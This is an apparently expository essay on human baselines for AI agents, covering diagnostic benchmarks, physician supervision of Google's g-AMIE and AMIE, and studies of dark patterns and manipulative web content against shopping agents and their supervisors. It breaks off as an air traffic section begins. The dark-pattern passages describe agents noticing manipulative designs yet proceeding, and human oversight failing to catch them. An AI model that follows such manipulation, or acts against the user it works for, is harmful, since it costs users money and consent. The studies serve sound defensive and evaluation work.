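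Working through a chat window may itself put physicians at a disadvantage. A doctor in the room might notice a rash while asking about something else, but the Gatekeeper mentions it only if someone asks about the skin. Models also diagnose less accurately when information is missing. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) gave models published cases of the same kind one step at a time. After the first step, o3's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in only 27% of cases.

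Whether these handicaps matter depends on what the baseline is meant to measure. A hospital considering giving an agent work that physicians now do needs to know how well physicians do it in normal practice, with their references and colleagues. Physicians' unaided skill matters when a reviewer has to spot an error without time to look anything up. Their performance through the interface matters if they will work that way, for example by checking the agent's cases in the same chat window. The question also comes up when clinicians follow an agent's restrictions under a supervising physician.

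The 19.9% measures unaided skill as it appears through this interface. It can't separate the two, and it says little about normal practice.

### What the references were worth

A later version of the study, published in Science in October 2026, also tested physicians with references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 36% on the complex cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. If the conditions were otherwise alike, references raised physicians' scores by 14 percentage points and closed a little under a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO. Some of that gain may have come from physicians finding the published case itself, which the original ban was meant to prevent.

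The choice of baseline also changed the system's reported advantage over physicians. In 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* described the system as more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. In 2026, Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* reported that it was more than twice as accurate. The system's score had hardly changed, but the physicians in the later comparison could look things up.

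The 2026 study added more typical cases from an emergency department, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. That gap is 33 points, compared with 47 points on the complex cases, even when physicians had references for those. Choosing difficult cases therefore seems to have exaggerated the agent's lead, though it remains large. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that results depended strongly on the underlying model and that the system's gains were limited in emergency cases.

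The original 304 cases included no healthy patients and no harmless conditions, so nobody could measure how often the agent would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one. For example, Ng said that an agent tested only on rare diseases might order a biopsy for a patient with an ordinary sore throat.

A study can measure a clinician's unaided skill and the value of references on the same case. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), clinicians worked on 302 published hard cases, first unaided and then with either search or an AI system. Because each clinician answered twice, the researchers could see what the help added without comparing different groups of doctors. But some of the improvement may come from thinking about the case for longer.

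Even the 36% doesn't measure normal practice, because the 2026 study compared the agent with individual physicians and left out specialist teams. Normal practice is also changing, because many clinicians now consult AI. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describes a study in JAMA of an AI reference platform. Three of the study's authors are from the company OpenEvidence. The platform had 703,265 monthly users among US clinicians by June 2026, and 35% to 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, were about something outside the clinician's own field. A family doctor facing a rare disease is in the same position, so a baseline that bars AI will become less and less like ordinary work.

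### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Researchers can measure this kind of handicap directly by varying what people are allowed to see. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) did this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients who had had chest X-rays. Their AI was an image classifier that took only the X-ray as input. A radiologist normally also sees the patient's clinical history, which here included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can change how a radiologist interprets the X-ray. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is probably pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

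The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the history and the AI's predictions.

| | No AI prediction | AI prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No history | X-ray only, the same input as the AI | X-ray and AI |
| History shown | X-ray and history, close to normal practice | X-ray, history and AI |

For each condition, such as an abnormality of the heart area, the radiologist stated a probability that the patient had it. The reference standard came from five experienced chest radiologists, who saw both the X-ray and the history. If their average probability was above 0.5, the condition counted as present. Agarwal and colleagues then measured the distance $Y$ between the radiologist's probability and the right answer, coded as 1 or 0. In simplified form, their model is

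$$Y = \alpha + \beta H + \gamma A + \delta HA$$

where $H$ is 1 if the radiologist saw the history and $A$ is 1 if the radiologist saw the AI's prediction. The coefficient $\beta$ is the change in error when a radiologist without AI help gets the history, so it measures what people lose when they have only the machine's inputs. The coefficient $\delta$ shows whether the history matters more or less once the AI's prediction is also on the screen.

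Access to the history reduced the average error by 4.0%, and $\delta$ was indistinguishable from zero. Restricting radiologists to the X-ray therefore handicapped them slightly. The 4.0% may be slightly too high, because the experts who set the reference standard had also seen the history, and radiologists with the same information would tend to agree with them. Access to reference materials made a much bigger difference in Microsoft's test, so an organiser can't assume that a restriction is harmless because it had little effect in another task.

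Radiologists differ widely in skill, so comparing separate groups would have required many more participants. Most participants therefore worked under all four conditions, reading different patients in each. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the experiment had made the radiologists less accurate. They compared the participants' answers with the reports Stanford's radiologists had written when the patients were first treated, and found no discernible difference in accuracy. Nori and colleagues could not make the same check, because their cases came from a journal and had no record of how ordinary generalists had diagnosed them.

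The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The radiologists moved towards the AI's answer, which helped when they had been unsure themselves but did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also treated it as independent evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just read. If a shadow on the image misleads both, the AI's agreement adds little evidence but makes the radiologist more confident. The researchers estimate that most cases would be best left to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The classifier is much older than today's models, so the 78% is out of date, but the mistake in combining the two opinions doesn't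 depend on how accurate the AI is.

### Newer results and other ways of scoring

Physicians came much closer to the AI in a comparison that Brodeur and colleagues published in Science in April 2026. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. allenlimd notes in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the model's advantage depended on how much information was available. The model received the patient's records instead of having to ask for each finding. The model and the cases also differed from Microsoft's, so the narrower gap can't be credited to the interface alone. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* to the claim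 that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency decisions, because the task was to give a second opinion and not to manage a patient.

Scoring rules can favour one side as well. In another part of the same study, according to allenlimd, the scorers gave points for up to 22 items in a treatment plan and took none away for unnecessary tests. That rule favours an AI that lists everything over a physician who names only the most useful steps. Microsoft's running cost discourages this because every extra test adds to the total.

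MAI-DxO's low costs are not typical of language models, however. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose. This fits Microsoft's own figures, in which the diagnostic costs of o3 without MAI-DxO were 2.6 times those of the physicians.

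*GraphDx* (2026) reused the agent system's design with three other language models in a different simulator, to compare it with a new agent. This tests whether the design works with other models, but not whether the physicians' 19.9% was a fair baseline.

An agent can also reach the correct diagnosis after an incomplete examination. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tests 31 models on 333 interactive cases and checks whether they asked the necessary questions and took the required clinical actions. Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but met every requirement in only 29.4%, mostly because it skipped required actions. Physicians may also skip steps when the diagnosis seems clear, so the 29.4% is hard to interpret until they are scored by the same rules.

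Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. If those physicians can examine the patients, look things up and consult specialists as usual, the study will show how MAI-DxO compares with normal practice, which the published cases could not show.

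## Clinicians and an AI system under the same supervising physicians

Microsoft's test compared an AI system with physicians who worked alone. A clinic could instead have a physician supervise the system. Many clinics already do this with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients themselves while a physician stays accountable for the care. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement at Google in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Experienced physicians reviewed work by an AI system, by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by early-career physicians, without knowing whether a person or the AI had done it.

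The system is g-AMIE, a restricted version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long surpassed, so the design of the comparison is now more interesting than the scores.

### From the chat to the supervisor's decision

In one of the 60 scenarios, an actor plays Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain that gets worse after meals. In a text chat, g-AMIE asks about her symptoms, medicines, family and diet, then sums up and asks whether it has missed anything. She adds that her vomit looked like coffee grounds, which suggests bleeding. When she asks whether it could be cancer, g-AMIE declines to discuss possible diagnoses and tells her a doctor will review the case.

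Like the AI system, the clinicians took histories by text chat and could not give patients a diagnosis or recommend tests, drugs or changes of habits tailored to their cases. The actors playing patients knew not to expect advice, but their scripts still included questions about diagnoses.

After each chat, the AI or the clinician wrote a SOAP note and drafted a message to the patient. A SOAP note is a standard medical note with sections for the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. For Amy Zhang, g-AMIE correctly listed a peptic ulcer as the most likely diagnosis and proposed an urgent camera examination of her stomach.

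A supervising physician then saw the transcript, note and message on one screen. The supervisor could edit the note and message, then had to either send the message or request a follow-up consultation. In Amy Zhang's case, the supervisor added safety advice to the message.

Vedadi and colleagues recruited 20 physicians with at most five years' experience for one arm. The other human arm had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, with medians of eight and six years of experience. In a randomised crossover design, each actor played the same scenario three times, once for each arm, so no arm got easier patients. Under UK guidance, physician assistants are expected to diagnose or manage the conditions in half of the scenarios on their own, but not those in the other half.

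The supervisors were another 20 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience, all of whom had supervised colleagues before. They were told to act as if they were responsible for the outcome, though no real patient was at risk. The blinding may have been imperfect, because g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'.

Finally, 19 more physicians rated each note and message before and after the supervisor's edits. They were also shown the scenario's correct diagnosis and next steps. Scoring both versions let them judge the supervisors as well as the people and the system under supervision.

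### Histories, diagnoses and forbidden advice

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats that kept to the advice rule | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Correct next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Messages that supervisors accepted, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
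| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The warning signs are ten items per scenario that examiners considered important for finding or ruling out serious conditions. A good clinician would not ask about all of them, so 100% is not the target. But g-AMIE also took fuller histories on the physician raters' other measures, such as how well it asked about medication and past illness.

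An automated grader produced the figures for diagnoses and next steps. It ran on the same model as g-AMIE, which could have biased it towards g-AMIE's wording. But the physician raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans, so any bias in the grader probably doesn't explain the ranking.

The clinicians recorded measurements such as temperature and blood pressure more reliably than g-AMIE, which often left that section empty. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants were also better at recommending suitable follow-ups. All three arms sometimes got the patient's account wrong, at rates of 12.5% for g-AMIE, 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 21% for the physicians. In one case, g-AMIE's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then listed the absence of such pain as a reason gallbladder inflammation was less likely.

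The advice rule was harder to score than it appears from the table. One rater judged each chat, and raters can disagree about what counts as individual advice. When three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE chats, they agreed on 80% of them. g-AMIE was rated as definitely giving individual advice in none of its chats, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 3 out of 60, and the physicians in 9. One of those physicians told a pregnant patient with epilepsy to have a blood test so that her medication could be adjusted, which would be good care in an ordinary clinic but came before any supervisor had seen the plan.

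### How much supervisors correct ordinary colleagues

Supervisors found a clinically significant reason to edit the plan in 50% of g-AMIE's notes. The same supervisors found such reasons in 58.3% of the plans by nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 60% of those by physicians, which makes the 50% figure a weaker argument against giving the system more freedom than it would be on its own. Across all sections of the notes and messages, Vedadi and colleagues found no significant difference in clinically significant edits between g-AMIE and the clinicians.

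A company that tests only its agent can't make this comparison. If reviewers correct half of an agent's drafts, the agent may be poor, the work may be a matter of taste, or the reviewers may edit everything they review. Having people do the same work under the same reviewers provides a human baseline for the correction rate, as a second clerk does for the agreement rate.

However, similar correction rates don't mean similar quality. Supervisors accepted exactly as many messages from g-AMIE as from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, 56 out of 60, yet the raters judged the overall result favourably in 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases and only 43.3% of theirs. A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose a share $e$ of drafts needs correction. The supervisor edits those drafts with probability $d$, and edits drafts that were fine with probability $f$. The correction rate is then

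$$c = ed + (1-e)f$$

If the supervisor treats everyone's drafts alike, the difference between the rates for colleagues ($h$) and the agent ($a$) is

$$c_h - c_a = (e_h - e_a)(d - f)$$

For example, suppose half of the colleagues' drafts need correction and a fifth of the agent's do. A supervisor who edits 60% of the drafts that need it and 40% of those that don't will correct 50% of the colleagues' drafts and 44% of the agent's. The gap is 30 points in drafts that need correction but only 6 points in drafts corrected. If the supervisor edits at random, the gap in corrections disappears.

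The model also gives a reason why supervisors should not know whether a colleague or the AI wrote a draft. If they trust the AI's work more or less than a colleague's, $d$ and $f$ differ between the arms, and the comparison partly measures the supervisors' attitudes.

The limited options on the screen may have raised the acceptance rates. In interviews after the study, supervisors said they wanted more ways to respond, such as calling the patient, ordering a test or sending an ambulance. A supervisor who would have preferred a quick phone call had to choose between the message and a whole new consultation.

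### Edits that did not help

Because the raters saw both versions of every note, they could tell whether the supervisors had improved the diagnoses.

| | Cases where edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 4 of 60 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 10 of 60 |
| Early-career physicians | 12 of 60 |

The edits made the diagnosis worse in 13 of g-AMIE's cases, more than three times as many as they improved. Edits to its plans tended to make the choice of tests worse and the follow-up recommendations better.

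Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the results may partly reflect regression towards the mean. g-AMIE's first diagnosis was usually right, so changing it could more easily do harm than good, while the clinicians' drafts had more to fix.

The supervisors also edited for reasons that earned no credit in the ratings. They often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasoning behind its diagnoses. Some had billing or the next clinician in mind. Nobody had told the supervisors what kind of clinic the patient was in, and the raters may have imagined a different one from theirs. Review still had clear benefits, since supervisors consistently corrected invented details and often added advice on when to seek more urgent care.

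The raters considered the supervisor's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. They most often objected to the editing, which they found inappropriate in 43.3% of cases. If Google had used the supervisors' edited diagnoses as the reference standard, it would have scored g-AMIE lower in 13 cases where the supervisor's version was worse.

None of the supervisors had training for the task, and practice might improve their edits. A clinic could also ask them to focus on facts and safety advice and to change a diagnosis only if they state a reason. Vedadi and colleagues didn't test this, but a clinic could, using the same before-and-after ratings.

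### What a review costs

Supervisors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than to review the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. A review took about 60% of the time that physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study, but the two studies had different physicians. Typing is slow, so a review may save less time when compared with a spoken visit.

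A nurse practitioner's note saved the supervisor slightly more time than g-AMIE's did. But the clinic also has to pay for the nurse practitioner's time with the patient, an expense it avoids with g-AMIE.

Another advantage of reviewing after the chat is that the physician doesn't have to be available while the patient is typing. Vedadi and colleagues contrast this with Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. The drawback of reviewing afterward is that nobody can step in during the conversation, so g-AMIE has to follow the advice rule without help.

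### Which people to compare with

The nurse practitioners and physician assistants beat the physicians on most measures, but this is weak evidence that they are better clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that they may have been more familiar with this kind of restricted intake. Physicians normally give advice as they go, and medical schools often teach them to link each question to a possible diagnosis, while nursing education puts more emphasis on the patient's history and experience. The physicians also had fewer years in practice, but among the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, those with more experience did not do significantly better than those with less.

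The shared rule was also easier for g-AMIE to follow, much as the ban on reference sources in Microsoft's test favoured the AI. One part of the system checked every reply for individual advice before the patient saw it, and could rewrite the reply up to three times. Google had tuned this check on the chats that the medical students had labelled. The clinicians received written instructions but no training. Equal help would have required a colleague to read each of their messages before it went out. Vedadi and colleagues call the workflow AI-centred and say that the study likely underestimates clinicians.

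The result depended on which clinicians g-AMIE was compared with. Its message acceptance rate was 13 percentage points higher than the physicians' and the same as that of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A developer who had recruited only early-career physicians could have reported a clear win for the system. The tie is also imprecise, since with 60 cases the 95% confidence interval for an acceptance rate of 93.3% runs from about 84% to 97%.

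As in Microsoft's test, the right comparison depends on the decision. A clinic considering g-AMIE for work its nurse practitioners do now needs to know how well those nurse practitioners do it in normal practice. Physicians who rarely work under supervision would be a poor substitute for them in the comparison. If the question is whether supervisors can handle the AI's drafts as well as a colleague's, the shared screen and format help, because they make the supervisor's task the same in every arm.

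For a clinic that doesn't delegate intake, the right baseline is an experienced physician who sees the patient alone. The study had no such arm, so it can't show whether a supervisor gives better care with g-AMIE than without it. It also left out clinicians who use AI to write their notes. Including them would show how much of g-AMIE's lead came from its writing and how much from its questions.

### What real patients added

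*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and their clinician received the transcript and a summary. The Lancet published the study in October 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

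Supervision in the Boston study was stricter than in the g-AMIE study, but the rule on giving advice was looser. A physician watched every chat live by video call and could stop it if, for example, the patient was in distress or at risk of harm. The study therefore didn't test whether review after the chat is safe. Live supervision also saves no supervising time, because it occupies a physician for the whole conversation. AMIE could tell patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss with their clinician.

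No supervisor had to stop AMIE in 100 completed chats. If the chats are a fair sample, the true rate of such stops is unlikely to be above about 3%. But the clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints, so the patients most likely to need an intervention were missing. Supervisors made remarks to three patients, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the Lancet version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats.

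For the 98 patients who also kept their appointment, three physicians read the medical records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. In 52 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement, often that of the clinician who had received AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was also high in the 46 cases with a confirming test, so the list's influence on clinicians is unlikely to explain the result.

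Brodeur and colleagues also addressed one weakness of the earlier comparison by letting the clinicians work normally. They saw patients in person or by video and could use the medical records, while AMIE had only the chat. Raters who did not know the source found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's large lead in the chat-only studies had disappeared, as one would expect if the chat had limited the clinicians.

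The clinicians' work was not independent of AMIE's, though. Clinicians had read AMIE's transcript in 44 of the 60 cases for which they returned a survey, and in 57% of those 44 they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. Some of the similarity may therefore come from AMIE's influence on the clinicians. The blinding was also imperfect. Raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

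The Boston study suggests that AMIE can take useful histories from real patients, at least with a physician watching. No clinicians took histories for comparison, so the study can't show whether three remarks in 100 chats is high or low. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Even with random assignment, that trial will provide a baseline for supervisors' corrections only if some patients give their histories to a nurse or junior doctor while the same supervisors watch.

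## Manipulative web pages shown to people and to agents

A dark pattern is a page design that steers users against their own interests, such as a consent box that is already ticked or a fee that appears only at checkout. Designers aim dark patterns at people, but agents that shop or subscribe for a user now encounter them too. Nobody was trying to mislead the supervisor in the clinic studies, but a manipulative page can mislead both the agent and its supervisor. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on such pages, then people, then people supervising an agent.

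### Sixteen websites with one trick each

The researchers built 16 websites in the style of well-known shops, social networks and video services, each with a single dark pattern. On one, a user who wants paper towels finds an extra item in the basket at checkout. On another, a user who subscribes to a content creator sees a checkbox whose label includes the words "if you would not like to avoid consenting".

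Six agents attempted the tasks first. Four were general language models that worked in a browser through the open-source software Browser Use. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were commercial products for operating a computer. All six were allowed to stop if they were stuck or unwilling to continue, since a person who leaves a suspicious page also avoids the trick.

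Then 22 people each did eight of the same tasks alone and eight while watching recordings of Operator. They did not know the study was about manipulation. The researchers rotated the tasks, so for each pattern 10 to 12 people worked alone and 10 to 12 supervised.

| Pattern | Agents on Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 that fell for it | Operator | People alone who fell for it | Supervisors who fell for it |
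|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-sharing clause deep in the terms | 3 of 3 | Asked the user | 80% | 67% |
| Subscribing means sharing data | 3 of 3 | Asked the user | 75% | 50% |
| Consent box already ticked | 3 of 3 | Asked the user | 67% | 20% |
| Pop-up that demands registration | 1 of 3 | Asked the user | 60% | 75% |
| Confusingly worded checkbox | 2 of 3 | Asked the user | 55% | 18% |
| Extra item in the basket | 3 of 3 | Avoided it | 30% | 0% |
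| Advert that looks like a search result | 2 of 3 | Avoided it | 30% | 8% |
| Repeated pop-up | 0 of 3 | Avoided it | 17% | 0% |
| Emotional sales language | 0 of 3 | Avoided it | 17% | 0% |
| Premium plan made to stand out | 0 of 3 | Avoided it | 9% | 0% |
| "Only 2 left" | 0 of 3 | Avoided it | 9% | 0% |
| Too many options | 1 of 3 | Avoided it | 0% | 0% |
| "300+ bought in past month" | 0 of 3 | Avoided it | 0% | 9% |
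| Countdown timer, guilt-inducing button or extra steps | 0 of 3 | Avoided them | 0% | 0% |

Operator never fell for a trick outright, but it stopped to ask the user on five patterns. People did worst on the same five. Working alone, they fell for these about two-thirds of the time, compared with about 10% for the other eleven. Claude Computer Use also asked the user on four of the five, but it fell for the disguised advert and the repeated pop-up.

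### Habit on one side, the task on the other

People mostly failed because they skimmed for anything that stood out. They missed the clause in the terms, or created an account because websites usually require one.

The agents sometimes noticed a manipulative design but proceeded anyway. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 noted that the consent box was already ticked, and left it ticked because the task didn't require them to change it. Claude 3.7 also noticed the duplicate item in its basket and paid for both. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a narrow focus on the assigned task, although an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice.

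A supervisor could help most with the extra item. All four Browser Use agents bought it, while seven of the ten people working alone noticed it and removed it. If supervisors were as alert as these people, they would cut such an agent's failure rate from 100% to 30%. For the clause in the terms, they would cut it only to 80%, because most people made the same error as the agents.

The agents' success against pressure tactics does not show that they recognised the tricks, and no agent recognised more than six of the 16. GPT-4o avoided the emotional sales pitch by choosing the first item with a reasonable price, and might have bought the manipulated product if that one had come first. People also often avoided tricks by luck, and the reason they gave most often was a personal preference, such as for a brand or a product picture.

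### How much the supervisors added

With supervision, the overall share of failures fell from about 28% to 16%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but their figures show ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Tran's *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, a Northeastern University article about the study, reports that people fell for the tricks even more often when supervising, but the study's figures contradict this.

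Operator accounts for some of the improvement. It had already avoided the trick on eleven patterns, so the supervisor only had to let the recording play. Supervisors still failed twice on these patterns, and at least one participant overruled the agent to choose a more popular product.

The five patterns on which Operator asked are a better test of the supervisors, who fell for the trick in 26 of 55 attempts, compared with 37 of 55 for people working alone. Most of the improvement came from the ticked box and the confusing checkbox, perhaps because a pause draws attention to something already on the screen. Pausing helped less with the buried clause, which the supervisor would have had to find and read. More supervisors than people working alone fell for the registration pop-up, but with so few participants this could easily be chance.

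Asking for permission therefore protects users only if they judge the request well, and Operator asked in the situations where people judge worst. Asking is still better than deciding without telling the user. *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) describes how browsing agents may answer cookie requests without the user knowing there was a decision to make.

Watching an agent also narrowed people's view of the page. Several participants looked only at the product Operator had chosen, and one later went back to the website and rejected that choice. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent acted as it did. After supervising the agent, participants reported seeing no deceptive design 66% of the time, compared with 59% after working alone.

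Tang and colleagues chose Operator for the supervision test because it was the strongest agent, and they didn't want supervisors merely to correct an obviously weak one. So they never tested supervision with an agent that would have bought the extra item in the basket, even though a person seemed most likely to help in that case.

### Oversight of a recording

Participants could pause the recording, let it continue if they approved, or skip it if they disagreed. Skipping had no consequences for them, whereas a real user who stops the agent may lose a subscription or have to finish the job by hand. Participants often stopped a run because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and these stops counted as avoiding the trick even if the participant hadn't noticed it. A supervisor who stopped every run would have avoided nearly every trick,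 and because the websites had no versions without tricks, the study could not measure how often supervisors would stop an agent for no good reason.

Participants watching the recording also couldn't take control of the browser, which might have helped. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that Operator lets users do this. A participant who spotted the ticked box could reject the whole run but couldn't untick the box.

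The failure rates for forced data sharing and registration may overstate how often people were deceived. On three of the websites, the only way to avoid the trick was to give up the task. A person who read that subscribing meant sharing data, and accepted this in return for free content, still counted as having failed. The scoring relied on the researchers' view of the user's interests, but some participants said they didn't mind sharing their data.

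An organiser also can't rely on supervisors to report their own lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which began with interviews of 12 people about everyday AI use, found that people often don't notice when they are paying less attention, though they can describe it afterwards.

### Two larger comparisons that disagree

Two other studies also gave people and agents the same manipulative pages, and covered more cases. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) inserted dark patterns into 55 real websites and tested 29 people and five agents. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) used 600 artificial tasks and 100 from saved real websites. Its 200 human participants had the same instructions and possible actions as the agents.

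| | People who fell for the trick | Agents that fell for the trick |
|---|---|---|
| *SusBench* | 32.5% | 31.7% to 37.6% |
| *DECEPTICON*, artificial tasks | 31.0% | 59.6% to 78.5% |
| *DECEPTICON*, real websites | 33.4% | 55.0% to 71.4% |

People did about equally well in both studies, so the studies disagree about the agents. Both teams tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the age of the models can't explain the disagreement. The difficulty of the *DECEPTICON* tasks doesn't explain it either, since the agents completed nearly all of the artificial ones when the researchers removed the tricks.

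The kind of task may explain part of the gap. False claims of popularity fooled the *SusBench* agents 6% to 7% of the time, and the *DECEPTICON* agents 60% to 94% of the time. In the *SusBench* example, the agent can decline a free trial. One *DECEPTICON* task is to buy the "best" air fryer, so the agent has to decide what counts as best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a large reasoning budget, closed a pop-up that promoted one of the fryers, then treated the promotion as a possible sign of quality and bought that fryer. A supervisor could prevent some of these errors by making the request more precise before the agent starts.

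The studies agree more on which tricks fool both people and agents. In *SusBench*, hidden information fooled people 82% of the time and agents 85% to 92%. Preselected options fooled people 56% of the time and agents 63% to 87%. In *DECEPTICON*, costs or products added without the user's consent fooled 55% of people, about the same rate as for the best agent. Similar rates don't prove that people and agents fail on the same pages, but *SusBench* also looked at individual tasks. Of the tasks where neither people nor any agent avoided the trick, half involved hidden information, and nearly all the rest involved confusing wording or preselected options.

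*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about malicious text in web pages. People also fell for many of the attacks that worked on agents, so simple human oversight may not reliably prevent failures. For hidden costs and consent boxes, a checklist that requires the agent to report every charge and ticked box is likely to help more than a person who only watches.

### The same page can look different

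People and agents may see different things on the same page. *SusBench* tested Claude Sonnet 4 in two set-ups. In one, Anthropic's own software gave the model only screenshots. In the other, Browser Use also gave it elements from the page's code and drew boxes around the parts it could click.

| Share that fell for the trick | People | Claude Sonnet 4, screenshots only | Claude Sonnet 4, Browser Use |
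|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up advert | 13.8% | 34.5% | 6.9% |
| Advert disguised as part of the page | 40.0% | 16.1% | 53.3% |

Some pop-ups had a close button that was hard to see. Browser Use found it in the code and marked it, while people and the screenshot-only agents had to spot it by eye. On some disguised adverts, Browser Use drew a box around the button but not the small word "Advertisement" above it, so the model may have taken the button for a real one. Guo and colleagues based these explanations on inspecting the agents' runs. The statistical evidence is weaker, because each figure came from only about 30 attempts and no two deciders differed significantly on any single pattern.

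If the explanations are right, the best reviewer depends on what the agent receives. A person looking at the whole page could catch adverts that a Browser Use agent mistakes for real buttons. For pop-ups with a faint close button, a second agent that reads the page's code may be a better check than a person.

### Newer agents

*DECEPTICON* suggested in 2025 that agents may become easier to manipulate as they grow more capable. Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate rose from about 38% to 71% as its reasoning budget increased, and larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL fell for more tricks than smaller ones. But the smallest version completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so it may have fallen for fewer tricks partly because it failed before reaching them.

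Tests of newer models suggest the opposite. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built two versions of each online marketplace, with the same products in both. One version used sponsored placement, late fees and similar tactics to steer buyers. In that version of a general shop, GPT-5 never bought the product that best fitted the request, while GPT-5.6-Sol bought it 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90.0% with more.

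This progress disappeared when the catalogue grew to 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6-Sol, again with more reasoning, found the best product in 90% of attempts on the honest version and in none of 50 attempts on the manipulative one. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product. Instructions to establish the user's goal before browsing and check the decision before buying raised its success to 80%.

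Misleading charts can redirect agents in a similar way. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 140 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the chart was misleading. GPT-5.4 completed 80.0% of the tasks with honest charts and 37.1% with misleading ones. In half of the tasks it could complete with an honest chart, the misleading chart led it to take the wrong action that the chart suggested.

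Both 2026 tests compare each agent's behavior on a manipulative page with its behavior on an honest one, which isolates the effect of the manipulation better than the 2025 study of Operator could. But they don't measure whether a person would catch what the newer agents miss. Few shoppers would read 88 pages of results, so a supervisor might well approve the same product from the first page.

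## Air traffic control, from the trainee exam to the shadow trial

Every instruction an air traffic controller gives a pilot changes the situation in which the controller gives the next one, which makes it hard to compare a controller and an agent decision by decision. Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, has approached this problem in two ways. Its researchers gave agents an exam designed for trainee controllers, and they planned a live trial in shadow mode, in which an agent works on real traffic but only the controllers' instructions reach the pilots.

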